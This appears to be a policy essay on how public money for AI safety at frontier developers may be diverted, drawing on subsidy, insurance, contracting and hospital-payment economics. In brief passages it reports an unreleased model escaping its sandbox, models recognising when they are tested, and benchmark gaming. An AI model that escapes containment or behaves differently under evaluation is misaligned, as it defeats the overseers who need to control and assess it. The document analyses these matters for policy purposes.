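Published papers may matter more in AI than in other industries. Arora and colleagues describe AI as an exception to companies' general retreat from basic research, and cite a count in which companies' share of papers at a leading machine learning conference rose from 10 per cent in 2004 to 30 per cent in 2016. Companies that do basic research are probably better at using other people's research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also shows that a published method can spread when it improves products, though a paper on a rare catastrophe may not get the same attention.

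A fall in a company's own research isn't always a loss. If a university invents a better way to monitor AI agents and a developer adopts it, the developer may spend less on monitoring and still have a safer model. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023, revised December 2025) estimates that American public research outside defence has returned 140 to 210 per cent since the Second World War, partly through higher productivity in business. The estimate is for the whole economy, not single companies, so public research can have high returns even where it displaces some private research.

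The source of the money also affects who can use the results. Howell and her colleagues followed researchers whose federal funding fell at 22 American universities. Their chance of founding a high-tech company nearly halved, their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent doubled, and they published less, especially basic and highly cited work. This was partly because companies had replaced the government as funders, and companies usually want to own what they pay for. If academic safety researchers came to depend on developers for funding, more of their findings might stay with one company, and the spillovers that justify public grants would shrink.

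### Higher payments to health insurers

The research studies are about what a company does with money meant for research. A government can also subsidise a company's product and let the company choose between a lower price, a better product and more profit. Medicare, America's public health insurance for older people, offers unusually good evidence on that choice. Its members can join a private plan through Medicare Advantage, and the government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each person who does.

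From 2001, new minimum payments raised what insurers received in 72 per cent of counties, by an average of about $600 a person each year, or 12 per cent. Cabral, Geruso and Mahoney (2018), in *Do Larger Health Insurance Subsidies Benefit Patients or Producers?*, compared these counties with the others before and after the change. Insurers passed on 45 per cent of the extra money as lower premiums and another 9 per cent as more generous benefits.

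Competition made a large difference. Insurers cut premiums by 74 cents for each extra dollar in the most competitive markets and by 13 cents in the least competitive. The higher figure is close to the 75 per cent that theory predicts for three equal rivals facing a straight-line demand curve. The lower one is far below the 50 per cent predicted for a monopolist with the same kind of demand, so demand or costs in those markets must differ from what the theory assumes. Cabral and colleagues could not assign competition at random, and counties with few insurers probably differ in other ways, so competition may not explain the whole gap.

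Duggan, Starc and Vabson (2014), in *Who Benefits when the Government Pays More?*, used a different feature of the same rules, which gave counties in metropolitan areas of at least 250,000 people a higher minimum payment than counties in slightly smaller areas with similar costs. Only about a fifth of the extra money reached patients as better coverage. A somewhat larger share became profit, and some of the rest seems to have gone to advertising. More insurers entered the market and more people joined private plans.

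The two estimates are hard to reconcile fully because they come from different sets of counties. The areas Duggan and colleagues studied were fairly concentrated. Those with the lower minimum had more than five insurers on average, but a few large ones dominated, so they were about as concentrated as markets with two or three equal firms. The straight-line theory predicts that insurers in such markets pass on 67 to 75 per cent. They passed on much less, so there is reason to distrust the formula when predicting how an AI developer would behave.

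For safety, the split between price and quality matters more than the total. In the study by Cabral and colleagues, five times as much money went into lower premiums as into better benefits. The newer *Association Between the Medicare Advantage Quartile Adjustment System and Plan Behavior*, which covers 2017 to 2021, similarly reports that higher payments reduced premiums but made no difference to most measures of plan generosity. Customers can see benefits and want them for themselves, so a developer with a general subsidy has even less reason to spend it on safeguards that protect people who aren't its customers.

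Medicare has tried to control where the money goes. Under rules that began in 2006, each insurer submits a bid stating what it will cost to cover its members. If the bid is below the government's benchmark, the insurer receives part of the difference. In the scheme's early years, it had to spend that share on extra benefits. *Long-Term Echoes of Short-Term Policy* (Buchmueller, Kaye and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that insurers raise their bids by about 50 cents when the benchmark rises by $1. The rule covers only the gap between the bid and the benchmark, which insurers can shrink by bidding higher. A government that paid a developer's stated testing costs would face the same difficulty, and would know much less about what a test of a frontier model should cost than Medicare knows about the cost of a hip replacement.

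### From these industries to frontier developers

The early grants in Howell's study worked best for firms that were short of cash, but frontier developers can raise billions. They are more like the larger companies that win repeated awards than a new energy firm with one idea and no investors. Her favourable result is therefore a poor guide to what frontier developers would do with public money, and Wallsten's result deserves more weight, despite its small sample.

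Developers are short of computing power, so public chips might help them as a $150,000 grant helps a start-up. But a start-up has only one project to spend its grant on, while a developer could use the public chips for testing and move its own chips from testing to training.

How close the work is to a product matters at least as much as who receives the money. A grant for making a chatbot more accurate resembles the projects in Wallsten's study, since the developer's customers will pay for accuracy anyway. A contract to study how a model might sabotage its own developer's research is closer to defence research, because few customers ask for it. The French result is more relevant to that contract. But developers already fund some such work, and the government can't easily see how much.

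Goolsbee's warning is probably more relevant to AI safety because few people have worked on frontier models, and the developers employ many of them. But machine learning researchers in other fields can move into safety faster than a chemist can become an aeronautical engineer, so the supply of safety researchers may be less rigid than it looks. Goolsbee also assumes that research budgets consist mainly of salaries, which doesn't fit companies that spend billions of dollars a quarter on compute. His reasoning still applies to compute while it is scarce, because a government that buys more of it for safety work may raise the price for others doing the same work.

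The findings of Arora and colleagues suggest a way around this shortage. If frontier companies gain more than others from trained people, paying for doctorates in AI safety could increase these companies' research without giving them money. It would also make the second and third rows of the table more likely than the first. However, a doctorate takes years, and graduates who join a developer may end up doing capability work.

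Medicare Advantage is the most useful comparison for subsidies that grow with use, such as paying part of businesses' bills for AI models. The small number of frontier developers suggests that they would keep much of the money, but Anthropic's price reductions in 2026 suggest that they would also pass some of it on. The share passed on would probably fall between the 13 and 74 per cent that Cabral and colleagues found, but that range is too wide to be of much use. The Medicare results have little bearing on a grant for a particular safety test, because such a grant wouldn't change the developer's prices.

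The insurance studies also include one hopeful finding, from Buchmueller and colleagues. Between 2012 and 2016 the government removed most of the difference in payments between larger and smaller metropolitan areas, but counties that had once received more still had more plans and more members afterwards. The researchers suggest this is because members seldom switch plans and insurers that have already paid to set up a network of doctors have little reason to leave. Similarly, a developer that used public money to build a secure testing facility might keep using the facility after the money stopped. However, the paper is a preliminary draft, and a testing facility is easier to put to other uses than a network of doctors.

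### The problem of size

The payments in these studies differ from the AI case most in their size. Medicare raised its payments by about 12 per cent, and defence and other public subsidies funded roughly a tenth of all research in the French survey. If the US government paid Anthropic $100 million, that would be a fraction of 1 per cent of the company's revenue. No study here covers a company for which the public payment was that small a share.

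The French estimate can't simply be scaled down to such a case. Moretti and colleagues assume that a given percentage rise in public money always produces the same percentage rise in private research. They get €0.85 by multiplying their estimate, 0.119, by the ratio of private to public money, which was about seven. If a developer spends £400 million a year of its own on safety and receives £4 million from the government, the ratio is 100, and the same formula gives the absurd result that one more public pound would lead the developer to spend another £11.90. The formula describes companies that already receive substantial public funding, and it doesn't work when the public share is tiny.

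Wallsten's figure doesn't have this mathematical problem, but it may not hold for very small sums either. A developer may not revise a budget of hundreds of millions of pounds because of a £200,000 grant, so the team that wins the grant might do more work. Or the finance department might count the grant towards what the team was already going to get. These studies can't distinguish between these two outcomes because they measure companies' whole research budgets. For small payments, it makes more sense to ask whether a particular test would have taken place without the money.

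Better evidence is possible for some recipients. Wallsten recommended that agencies fund a few proposals at random, or at least publish the names of the firms that narrowly missed out. AISI could do this with its grants to outside researchers, who are numerous enough for a comparison like Howell's. There are too few frontier developers for such a comparison, so the government could instead ask each developer for its testing plans before offering money, and pay only for tests the plans leave out. But a developer that expected this offer would have a reason to leave out tests it intended to run anyway.

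## Whether money for safety stays out of capability work

Public money for safety can end up supporting capability work in two ways. It can free the developer's own cash, chips and staff, for example when a government pays for a test that the developer had already planned. The safety work can also make models more capable, even if the developer would never have paid for that work itself. Honest disclosure of developers' testing plans would help a government avoid freeing resources, but developers could still use safety findings to improve their products.

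### One pool of chips

Compute moves easily between uses. The same chip can check a model for dangerous knowledge and later help train its successor. Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic plans this pool as a whole, not workload by workload. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

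Anthropic doesn't disclose its spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, though it acknowledges that safety research and model development compete for compute, money and skilled researchers. The closest public figure is for one week in July 2026, when about 6 per cent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. The true share may be higher, because the company classed work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally, Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Compute is also an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

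It would be hard to detect whether money for safety had freed up a company's own funds for capability work. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6 per cent of that went to safety, safety compute came to about $356 million. Another $10 million, as much as CAISI's yearly budget, would raise the share to just under 6.2 per cent. Gan notes that Anthropic's estimate relies on best-effort labels, and an auditor with nothing better could not tell whether the company had added the $10 million to its own safety spending or cut that spending to match.

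Cash is even easier to move, and Anthropic has plenty. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A $10 million grant wouldn't let it buy anything it couldn't already afford.

Chips are scarcer, but a contract that pays only what they cost may attract mostly tests that need no subsidy. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. If it had to turn customers away to run a new test, a payment equal to the cost of the chips would replace about a seventh of the lost revenue. The company would lose money by accepting, unless it had planned to run the test anyway. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic could rent extra chips, as it did at a premium in the third quarter, or if it turned away the customers who paid least.

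### When a safety method improves the product

Training from human feedback is the best-known case of safety research that made models more able. Its inventors wanted to give AI systems goals too vague to write as a formula, a central problem in alignment. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model it had released two years earlier. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way, and its release in November 2022 brought a great deal of money and attention to language models.

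A government that had funded this research in 2017 would have got what it wanted, because the method makes models better at following instructions and refusing harmful requests. The funding would also have helped developers sell their models and pay for larger ones.

Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, argued in 2023 that the research was still worth doing. He thought that companies would have found other ways to make their models useful, and that without the method people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more abrupt change. He may well be right. But if companies would soon have found something similar themselves, a public grant for the method would have done little harm but also added little safety.

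Newer safety work raises the same problem to different degrees. A monitor that catches an AI agent's mistakes lets a business trust the agent with longer jobs, which makes the product more valuable. A study of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen does much less for ordinary customers.

### A race in which compute buys both

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models what happens when compute becomes cheaper for developers racing each other. Each developer buys compute and splits it between safety and performance. Higher performance makes a developer more likely to win, so one with twice the performance of its only rival has a two in three chance. A disaster wipes out the winner's prize and harms every developer.

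Two formulas connect compute with its results:

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. Odds of 9 mean a 90 per cent chance of a safe outcome. The exponent β measures how quickly performance grows with compute, and α does the same for safety. The exponent θ measures how much harder a more capable model is to make safe. The constants A and B describe how productive the developer is at each kind of work.

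If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). The table shows the effect of quadrupling both when α and β are 0.5 and the odds start at 9. Performance doubles in every row.

| θ | Change in the odds of safety | Chance of a safe outcome, from 90 per cent | Safety compute needed to keep the odds at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 41 per cent | 92.7 per cent | 2 times as much |
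| 1 | none | 90 per cent | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | down 29 per cent | 86.4 per cent | 8 times as much |

In the last row, the developer spends four times as much on safety as before, but its model is more dangerous. Its safety budget has kept pace with its performance budget, but each gain in performance makes the model so much harder to control that this isn't enough.

Developers in the full model choose how much compute to buy and how to split it, so they don't have to multiply both by four, but Jensen and colleagues find the same dividing line. When developers are identical, cheaper compute for all of them lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in the table, and raises safety if θ is smaller. They computed each developer's best response to the others repeatedly until no developer could gain by changing. They then checked the result at many parameter values, so it is a pattern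 in the model and not a theorem.

Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which helpful and harmless models improved similarly with size, which suggests a low value for everyday harms. There is reason to expect a higher value for more serious harms, because more capable models are probably better at noticing when they are being tested. Anthropic's prospectus calls a model's potential to know that it is being tested a "significant limitation" on assessing its safety, according to The Indian Express. General support for compute, including research tax relief, therefore looks riskier the more one worries about deliberate deception by models.

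The subsidy in this model covers all of a developer's compute, since the government can't control whether the chips go to safety or performance. Paying for safety compute alone would be better, but the formulas suggest that some of the safety gain would still be lost to performance work. Once a developer is more likely than not to avoid a disaster, more safety compute makes performance compute more profitable, if its rivals don't react. This is because a disaster is less likely to destroy the prize, and each further gain in performance adds less to that risk. The developer may then use more performance compute, giving up part of the added safety.

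### Subsidising one developer

A government could also subsidise compute for one developer but not its rivals. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can make the chance of disaster as small as the government likes. The rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can stop worrying about performance and use its compute for safety. This assumes the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that also wanted better models for their own sake would keep putting compute into performance.

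Smaller subsidies can reduce safety. Unless θ is low, safety falls at first as one developer's compute gets cheaper, and improves only when that developer's lead becomes large. Public safety budgets are far too small to create such a lead, as Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. A subsidy on the present scale might therefore reduce safety, although its effect either way would be tiny.

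Which developer to favour depends on θ and on who can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues compare developers when one of them pays half price:

- If one developer is better at producing performance and θ is moderately high, it is best to subsidise that developer. It feels less pressure from its rival and can spend more on safety. At still higher values of θ, it is best to subsidise nobody.
- If θ is low and every developer can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the weaker one. Helping the leader widens the gap and pushes the weaker developer to cut corners.
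- If one developer thinks safety is hard to achieve and its rival thinks it is very easy, it is better to subsidise the pessimist, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. If their beliefs differ only a little, this often makes things worse.
- If one developer simply has more to lose from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the other. The cautious developer won't compromise much on safety to catch up, while the reckless one will.

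The last result is hard to accept. If a government announced a subsidy for the most reckless developer, the others would also have a reason to become reckless, which the model leaves out because it covers a single race. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that funding the most responsible company necessarily makes everyone safer. Some people in the field similarly worry that safety research could help careless developers gain ground if only careful ones adopt the costly new safeguards it produces.

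### Who gives up the compute

Jensen and colleagues assume that developers can buy as much compute as they want. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, treats a developer's compute as fixed, which is closer to the situation of companies that order most of their chips years ahead. Under Gan's assumption, more compute for safety means less for serving customers or for capability research, and Gan asks which of the two should be reduced.

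The model covers the period from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms the top human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the developer's compute doubles every six months. In the baseline, the developer uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers. A regulator wants the lowest possible chance of a permanent loss of human control over AI. It cannot delay any stage of progress by more than 12 months, and in the main case it cannot reduce customers' service by more than 11.5 per cent of what they would have had during the period.

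Taking compute for safety from customers leaves capability on schedule, while taking it from capability research slows progress. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time to learn before each more dangerous model arrives, but the developer also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models. Because the speed of research depends on the square root of the compute it uses, halving research's share postpones the end of the period by only about four months.

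Gan's main result is that the better source of compute for extra safety work depends on how much compute customers can use once the period ends and capability research no longer needs its share. If they can use more than 63.5 per cent of all compute, they lose a lot from delay, so they should accept less service now to free compute for the extra safety work. If they can use less, capability research should give up compute too. The table shows some of the outcomes.

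| Plan | Research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50 | 5 | 45 | 75 per cent |
| Customers pay, at a steady rate | 50 | 14.8 | 35.2 | 57.7 per cent |
| Research pays, at a steady rate, when customers can't use more than 45 per cent | 40.7 | 14.3 | 45 | 54.8 per cent |
| Customers pay, mostly early in the period | 50 | over a third at first, then falling to 5 | the rest | 51.0 per cent |

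The catastrophe probabilities are assumptions. Gan takes the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the productivity of safety research to match another of the group's judgements. The last column therefore shows what those judgements imply, not how dangerous AI is. The 63.5 per cent threshold doesn't depend on the starting probability and would be the same if full speed carried a 25 per cent risk.

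The threshold depends on how much compute capability research already uses. If its share is above about 64 per cent, compute for safety should come from capability research however much customers can use, because each percentage point taken from research causes less delay. Gan calculates that at least 73 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that the compute should come from research. That figure includes free users. Without them, Tom's Hardware's estimate is at least 66 per cent, which still includes internal use and some safety work. Subtracting 6 per cent of that for safety work leaves about 62 per cent, just below 64 per cent. Anthropic's accounts therefore don't settle the question, but they make Gan's conclusion plausible.

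Gan also allows for capability spillovers by assuming that a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of research compute. Moving 10 percentage points of compute from customers to safety then speeds up capability research by about 2 per cent, although research gets no extra chips. Moving the 10 points from research to safety slows capability research by about 8 per cent, compared with 11 per cent without spillovers.

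In this model, the spillover from safety research into capability does little direct harm. With 14.5 per cent of compute in safety, it raises the chance of catastrophe from 58.1 to 58.7 per cent. The risk can be up to 5.9 percentage points higher if the regulator does not know about the spillover. Because capability arrives sooner, customers lose less service than the regulator had allowed for, and an informed regulator would use the difference for more safety work. Not knowing how productive safety research is adds almost no risk, because the best plan within the regulator's limit on lost service barely changes.

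Gan's model probably understates spillovers because it has only one developer. Training from human feedback spread to every developer, and in a race each would have a reason to use the gain to develop AI faster.

Gan's regulator can also order a developer to move compute, while a government with a grant can only offer money. If the contract doesn't specify where the compute comes from, the developer decides. Gan infers from the prospectus that Anthropic already protects its research by selling customers less compute than they would buy. If so, the company would probably run a publicly funded test on compute it would otherwise have sold to customers, and capability work would continue as before.

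### Paying for measured work

A government could try to avoid these problems by paying a developer for results, regardless of how it uses its chips. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why this can go wrong when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, even if they care about both.

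The same could happen with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. A hypothetical developer has 100 safety staff. Some train the model to refuse the dangerous requests in a government benchmark, and the rest search for dangers that nobody has listed yet. With m people on the benchmark and u on the search, their work is worth 6√m + 8√u to the developer and 10√m + 20√u to the public. The developer benefits most by putting 36 people on the benchmark and 64 on the search, which gives the public a benefit of 220.

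The government now pays for benchmark scores, which adds 10√m to what the developer earns. The developer moves 44 people from the search to the benchmark, leaving 80 on the benchmark and 20 on the search. Scores go up, but the public benefit falls from 220 to 179. The developer could get back to 220 by hiring, but with the same split it would need about 151 safety staff, and experienced people are scarce.

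Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a fixed payment can be better than a reward for measured results when the unmeasured work matters and the worker has some reason of their own to do it. But a developer can use a fixed payment to cover spending it had already planned, so the payment may not lead to any additional safety work. If a government rewards measured results instead, the developer may neglect safety work that is harder to measure.

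They also suggest two solutions. One is to give the measurable work and the rest to different people. A government could pay one team for benchmark scores and fund another to search for unknown dangers, though a developer that controls both teams can still move staff between them. The other is to restrict what else a worker may do, instead of rewarding output that nobody can measure well. Reserving chips for safety work is one such restriction.

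### Quality that a contract can't describe

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should hire a private contractor instead of using its own employees. Their main example is prisons. A contract can set the number of guards, but it can't describe every way a guard might mistreat prisoners. A private contractor keeps the full saving from any cost cut that the contract doesn't forbid, even if quality suffers. If the contractor thinks of an improvement that the contract doesn't mention, it has to bargain for extra money, and in the model it gets half the benefit.

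An AI developer with a £10 million testing contract might find that a cheaper automated test would save £1 million but miss unusual attacks that do £3 million of harm. If the contract allows the cheaper test, the developer can switch and keep the £1 million. It might also think of a better test that would cost £1 million to develop and prevent £1.6 million of harm. If it would receive only £800,000 for the better test, it would not develop it. Both decisions would leave the public worse off without breaching the contract.

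Public employees have weaker reasons to cut costs or innovate, because they need the government's approval to make changes and the government can carry out much of an idea without them. Hart and colleagues therefore favour public provision where cost cuts can do great damage and innovation matters little. Frontier safety meets only the first condition, because cost cuts could be very damaging but the field also badly needs new ideas.

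A contract that pays for benchmark scores draws staff away from work that the benchmark doesn't cover. It also lets the developer reach the target in the easiest way, perhaps with a filter that recognises the style of the questions. Ordinary contractors might avoid such shortcuts for fear of losing the next contract, but frontier developers have less reason to worry, since even a $100 million safety contract would be a tiny part of their revenue.

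### Matching funds

Contract terms can reduce these problems, though each has its own weakness. Under a matching scheme, the government adds a pound for each pound the developer spends on safety. This halves the developer's cost of additional safety work, so it should have more effect than a lump sum.

The cost of matching to the government depends on the level of spending at which it starts. The developer in the earlier example, which spends £40 million on safety without support, would raise the total to £80 million at half price. If the government matches everything the developer spends, each pays £40 million. If it matches only what the developer spends above £40 million, the developer pays £60 million and the government pays £20 million for the same total.

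The cheaper version requires the government to know what the developer would have spent on safety anyway. If the developer persuades officials that the figure was £30 million, the government pays £25 million. Using last year's spending as the figure avoids a dispute over it, but a developer that expects this has a reason to spend less this year.

Matching funds also give companies a reason to label more of their work as safety. When work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability, which was the stricter choice. If the government had matched every dollar of safety compute, the company would have had a strong reason to count that work as safety instead. Public money could then have paid for research like training from human feedback, which also improves the product.

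### Ring-fenced compute

A government could provide chips that a developer may use only for safety, but the developer could still move its own chips from safety work to training. To prevent that, the contract has to cover the developer's total safety compute, including its own chips.

A minimum for the total would work better, but it requires accounts that developers don't yet keep. Gan points out that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but have more trouble telling safety research from capability research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute, and says it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor the figures. If it does, a contract could be based on those figures. The White House accord doesn't provide such a basis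 because it sets no amount of compute for safety research.

OpenAI's broken promise to one of its safety teams shows that pledges are unreliable without such accounts. In July 2023 the company pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on the control of AI much smarter than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported, from several people who knew the team's work, that the team had never come close to getting 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after the pledge.

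The pledge was also weaker than it sounded. OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the compute it had in 2023, which is a fixed amount, and its total compute was growing fast. If that total had doubled every year, the promised compute would have been 1.25 per cent of it by 2027. OpenAI didn't specify how it would count the compute or spread it over the four years, and no outsider had the right to check or to demand a remedy. A public contract could fix each of these problems.

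In August 2026 OpenAI devoted a similar share of compute to safety monitoring. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, describes how much compute the new monitoring uses. This didn't fulfil the old pledge, because that compute was promised to research and monitoring is an ongoing operation. But it suggests that OpenAI can find the compute when a failure threatens its own plans.

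### Payment on verified results

The government can avoid some of the difficulty by paying only for results that an outside tester has confirmed. For example, it might pay if a tester spends a month attacking a new model and can't get it to help with a biological weapon. The government then doesn't need to know which chips the developer used or what the developer called the work. Using tests that the developer hasn't seen also makes it harder to train a model just for the score.

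If the government pays a developer for each flaw it finds and repairs, a careless developer could earn more than a careful one because it has more flaws to find. It is better to pay for how well the finished model resists attack. But a developer could still collect the payment for a model that would have resisted attack just as well without it. The government should therefore set the standard above what existing models achieve, and be willing to pay nothing if no developer reaches it.

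This approach suits safeguards against known kinds of misuse much better than it suits basic alignment research, because nobody can yet test whether a model will remain under control when it is more capable than its testers. Grants for particular projects are probably better for alignment research, even though developers can absorb the money more easily.

### Publication duties

A duty to publish lets rivals and outside researchers use publicly funded work and makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad result, but it can also spread capability gains. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the conflict. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,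 saying this was confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

That may be a good reason, but it would also be a convenient excuse, and readers can't check which it was. METR did have the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement in November 2026 with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

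A government could copy these terms and add the right to show the full evidence to its own experts, a right that private assessors seldom get. The public would then see that material was missing, and someone outside the company would know whether there was a good reason.

A duty to publish may also help a government choose what to fund. A developer that expects to profit from a method will be reluctant to share it with rivals, so it will probably pay for that research itself. It has less reason to refuse public money for work with little commercial value, which is the work least likely to happen without it.

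## What providers do to quality when public payment falls

Governments also cut payments, and a developer that did more safety work because of public money might do less once the money stopped. The best evidence on such cuts comes from American hospitals. Congress has changed what Medicare pays them many times since the 1980s, and researchers have tracked the hospitals' prices, staff and patients afterward. Hospitals are very different from frontier developers, so it helps to know first why a cut would lower quality.

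### Price, margin and quality

When the government sets the price, a provider can attract more customers only by being better. Suppose it receives p for each customer, spends c on serving one, and attracts aq customers if its quality is q. Quality costs kq²/2 in total, so each improvement costs more than the one before. Profit is

(p − c)aq − kq²/2

Another unit of quality earns a(p − c) from new customers and costs kq. The provider keeps improving until the two are equal, at

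q = a(p − c)/k

If p is 10, c is 6, a is 2 and k is 1, quality is 8, and the provider has 16 customers and makes a profit of 32. If the government cuts p to 8, quality falls to 4 and profit to 8. This 20 per cent price cut halves quality because it halves the margin on each customer, which is the provider's reason to attract customers. A provider with a larger margin reduces quality proportionally less. If serving a customer cost 1.5 instead of 6, the same price cut would lower quality from 17 to 13, or by about 24 per cent.

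Most providers also have private customers, and many can't give them different quality from publicly funded customers. Suppose private buyers keep paying 10 while the government cuts its price to 8. The provider responds to the average price, so the effect depends on what share of its customers the government pays for.

| Share of customers the government pays for | Quality before the cut | Quality after the cut |
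|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 8 | 4 |
| 50 per cent | 8 | 6 |
| 10 per cent | 8 | 7.6 |
| 1 per cent | 8 | 7.96 |

A lump sum works differently. If the government also gives the provider a fixed 10 a year, profit rises from 32 to 42, but the 10 doesn't appear in the formula for q. When the government withdraws it, profit goes back to 32 and quality stays at 8. There are three exceptions:

- The provider is short of cash. Quality of 8 costs 32, and the provider has to spend that before customers pay. If it has only 22 without the grant and nobody will lend it the rest, it can afford quality of about 6.6.
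- The provider values quality for itself. A charity that spends every surplus on better care will provide less care when the surplus shrinks.
- The provider leaves the market. If it also has fixed costs of 35 a year, it makes 7 with the grant and loses 3 without it.

### The cuts of 1997

Medicare pays hospitals a set price for each admission, based mainly on the diagnosis. The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 cut these prices and permanently changed the formulas for extra payments, such as those to teaching hospitals. Some hospitals therefore lost much more than others, for reasons they couldn't control.

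Wu and Shen (2011), in *The Long-term Impact of Medicare Payment Reductions on Patient Outcomes*, used this difference to study heart attacks at about 1,400 urban hospitals between 1995 and 2005. Because a hospital's actual Medicare income depends partly on its own choices, including how it describes its patients' illnesses, they predicted each hospital's loss by applying the new rules to its 1996 patients. The quarter of hospitals with the largest predicted cuts lost $616 per patient, counting all patients, while the quarter with the smallest gained $260. Wu and Shen then compared changes in the two groups' death rates, adjusting for patients' age, sex, race and other illnesses.

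The table shows the change at hospitals with large cuts, relative to those with small ones, in percentage points.

| Medicare heart-attack patients who died | 1998–2000 | 2001–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Within 7 days | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Within 30 days | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Within 90 days | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| Within a year | 0.1 | 1.6 |

None of the differences in the first period is statistically significant. In the second period, all are significant except the difference in hospital deaths. The 90-day difference means roughly one more death for every 74 patients. Death rates fell at hospitals with small cuts and stayed about the same at hospitals with large ones, so neither group had an absolute rise.

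Staffing changed first. Between 1998 and 2000, the hospitals with large cuts each employed about 15 fewer registered nurses than they would have if they had followed the other group, and the gap later grew to 20. Their yearly operating costs per bed were about $15,000 lower in the first period and $68,000 lower in the second. Wu and Shen suggest that hospitals had some slack in the late 1990s, so the early savings did little harm and the later ones did more. This explanation fits the timing, but it doesn't prove that having fewer nurses caused the deaths.

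Hospitals with large cuts also sent patients home about a quarter of a day sooner. Some patients who would have died in hospital may have died at home instead, which would explain why deaths in hospital show no effect. An official who tracked only deaths in hospital would have concluded that the cuts were harmless.

A 1 per cent loss of Medicare payment was associated with about 0.3 per cent more deaths. The figure is 0.2 per cent in the published version of the study, according to the blog Healthcare Economist. A 20 per cent cut would therefore mean 4 to 6 per cent more deaths, which is serious but much smaller than the halving of quality in the worked example. Heart attacks are also an odd test of that example, because patients in ambulances seldom compare hospitals. The extra deaths more likely came from cost-cutting that affected the whole hospital.

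Other explanations remain possible. Heart-attack patients at the hospitals with large cuts became slightly older, and these hospitals treated about 20 fewer such patients a year, so their doctors had less practice. Wu and Shen think both changes are too small to explain the results. But they can't rule out that hospitals with small cuts improved faster after 2001 for some other reason.

### Services that start to lose money

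*The Impact of Profitability of Hospital Admissions on Mortality* (Lindrooth, Konetzka and colleagues, 2013) compared services, such as heart surgery and psychiatry, rather than hospitals, using 17 million Medicare admissions from 1997, 2001 and 2005. In 1997 Medicare paid hospitals on average 21 per cent more than its patients cost them, but by 2005 it paid only 1 per cent more. Some services fared much worse than others. Orthopaedic surgery went from a 24 per cent profit to a 5 per cent loss.

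Deaths rose relative to the trend in services whose profits fell most, but only slightly. Losing 19 cents of profit per dollar of cost was associated with one or two more deaths per 10,000 patients. Deaths were more sensitive to payment in services that had become unprofitable than in those that still made money.

This effect is far weaker than the one Wu and Shen found, perhaps because the study compares one service with another. If a hospital employs fewer nurses on every ward, all its services get worse together, and such a comparison will miss most of the harm. The more useful result may be that the harm is concentrated in services that no longer cover their costs. Lindrooth and colleagues calculate that Medicare could have prevented between 700 and 13,000 deaths nationally, for the same total spending, by evening out what it paid for different services. The range is very wide, but the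 direction makes sense, because a hospital has less reason to cut a service that still earns a good profit.

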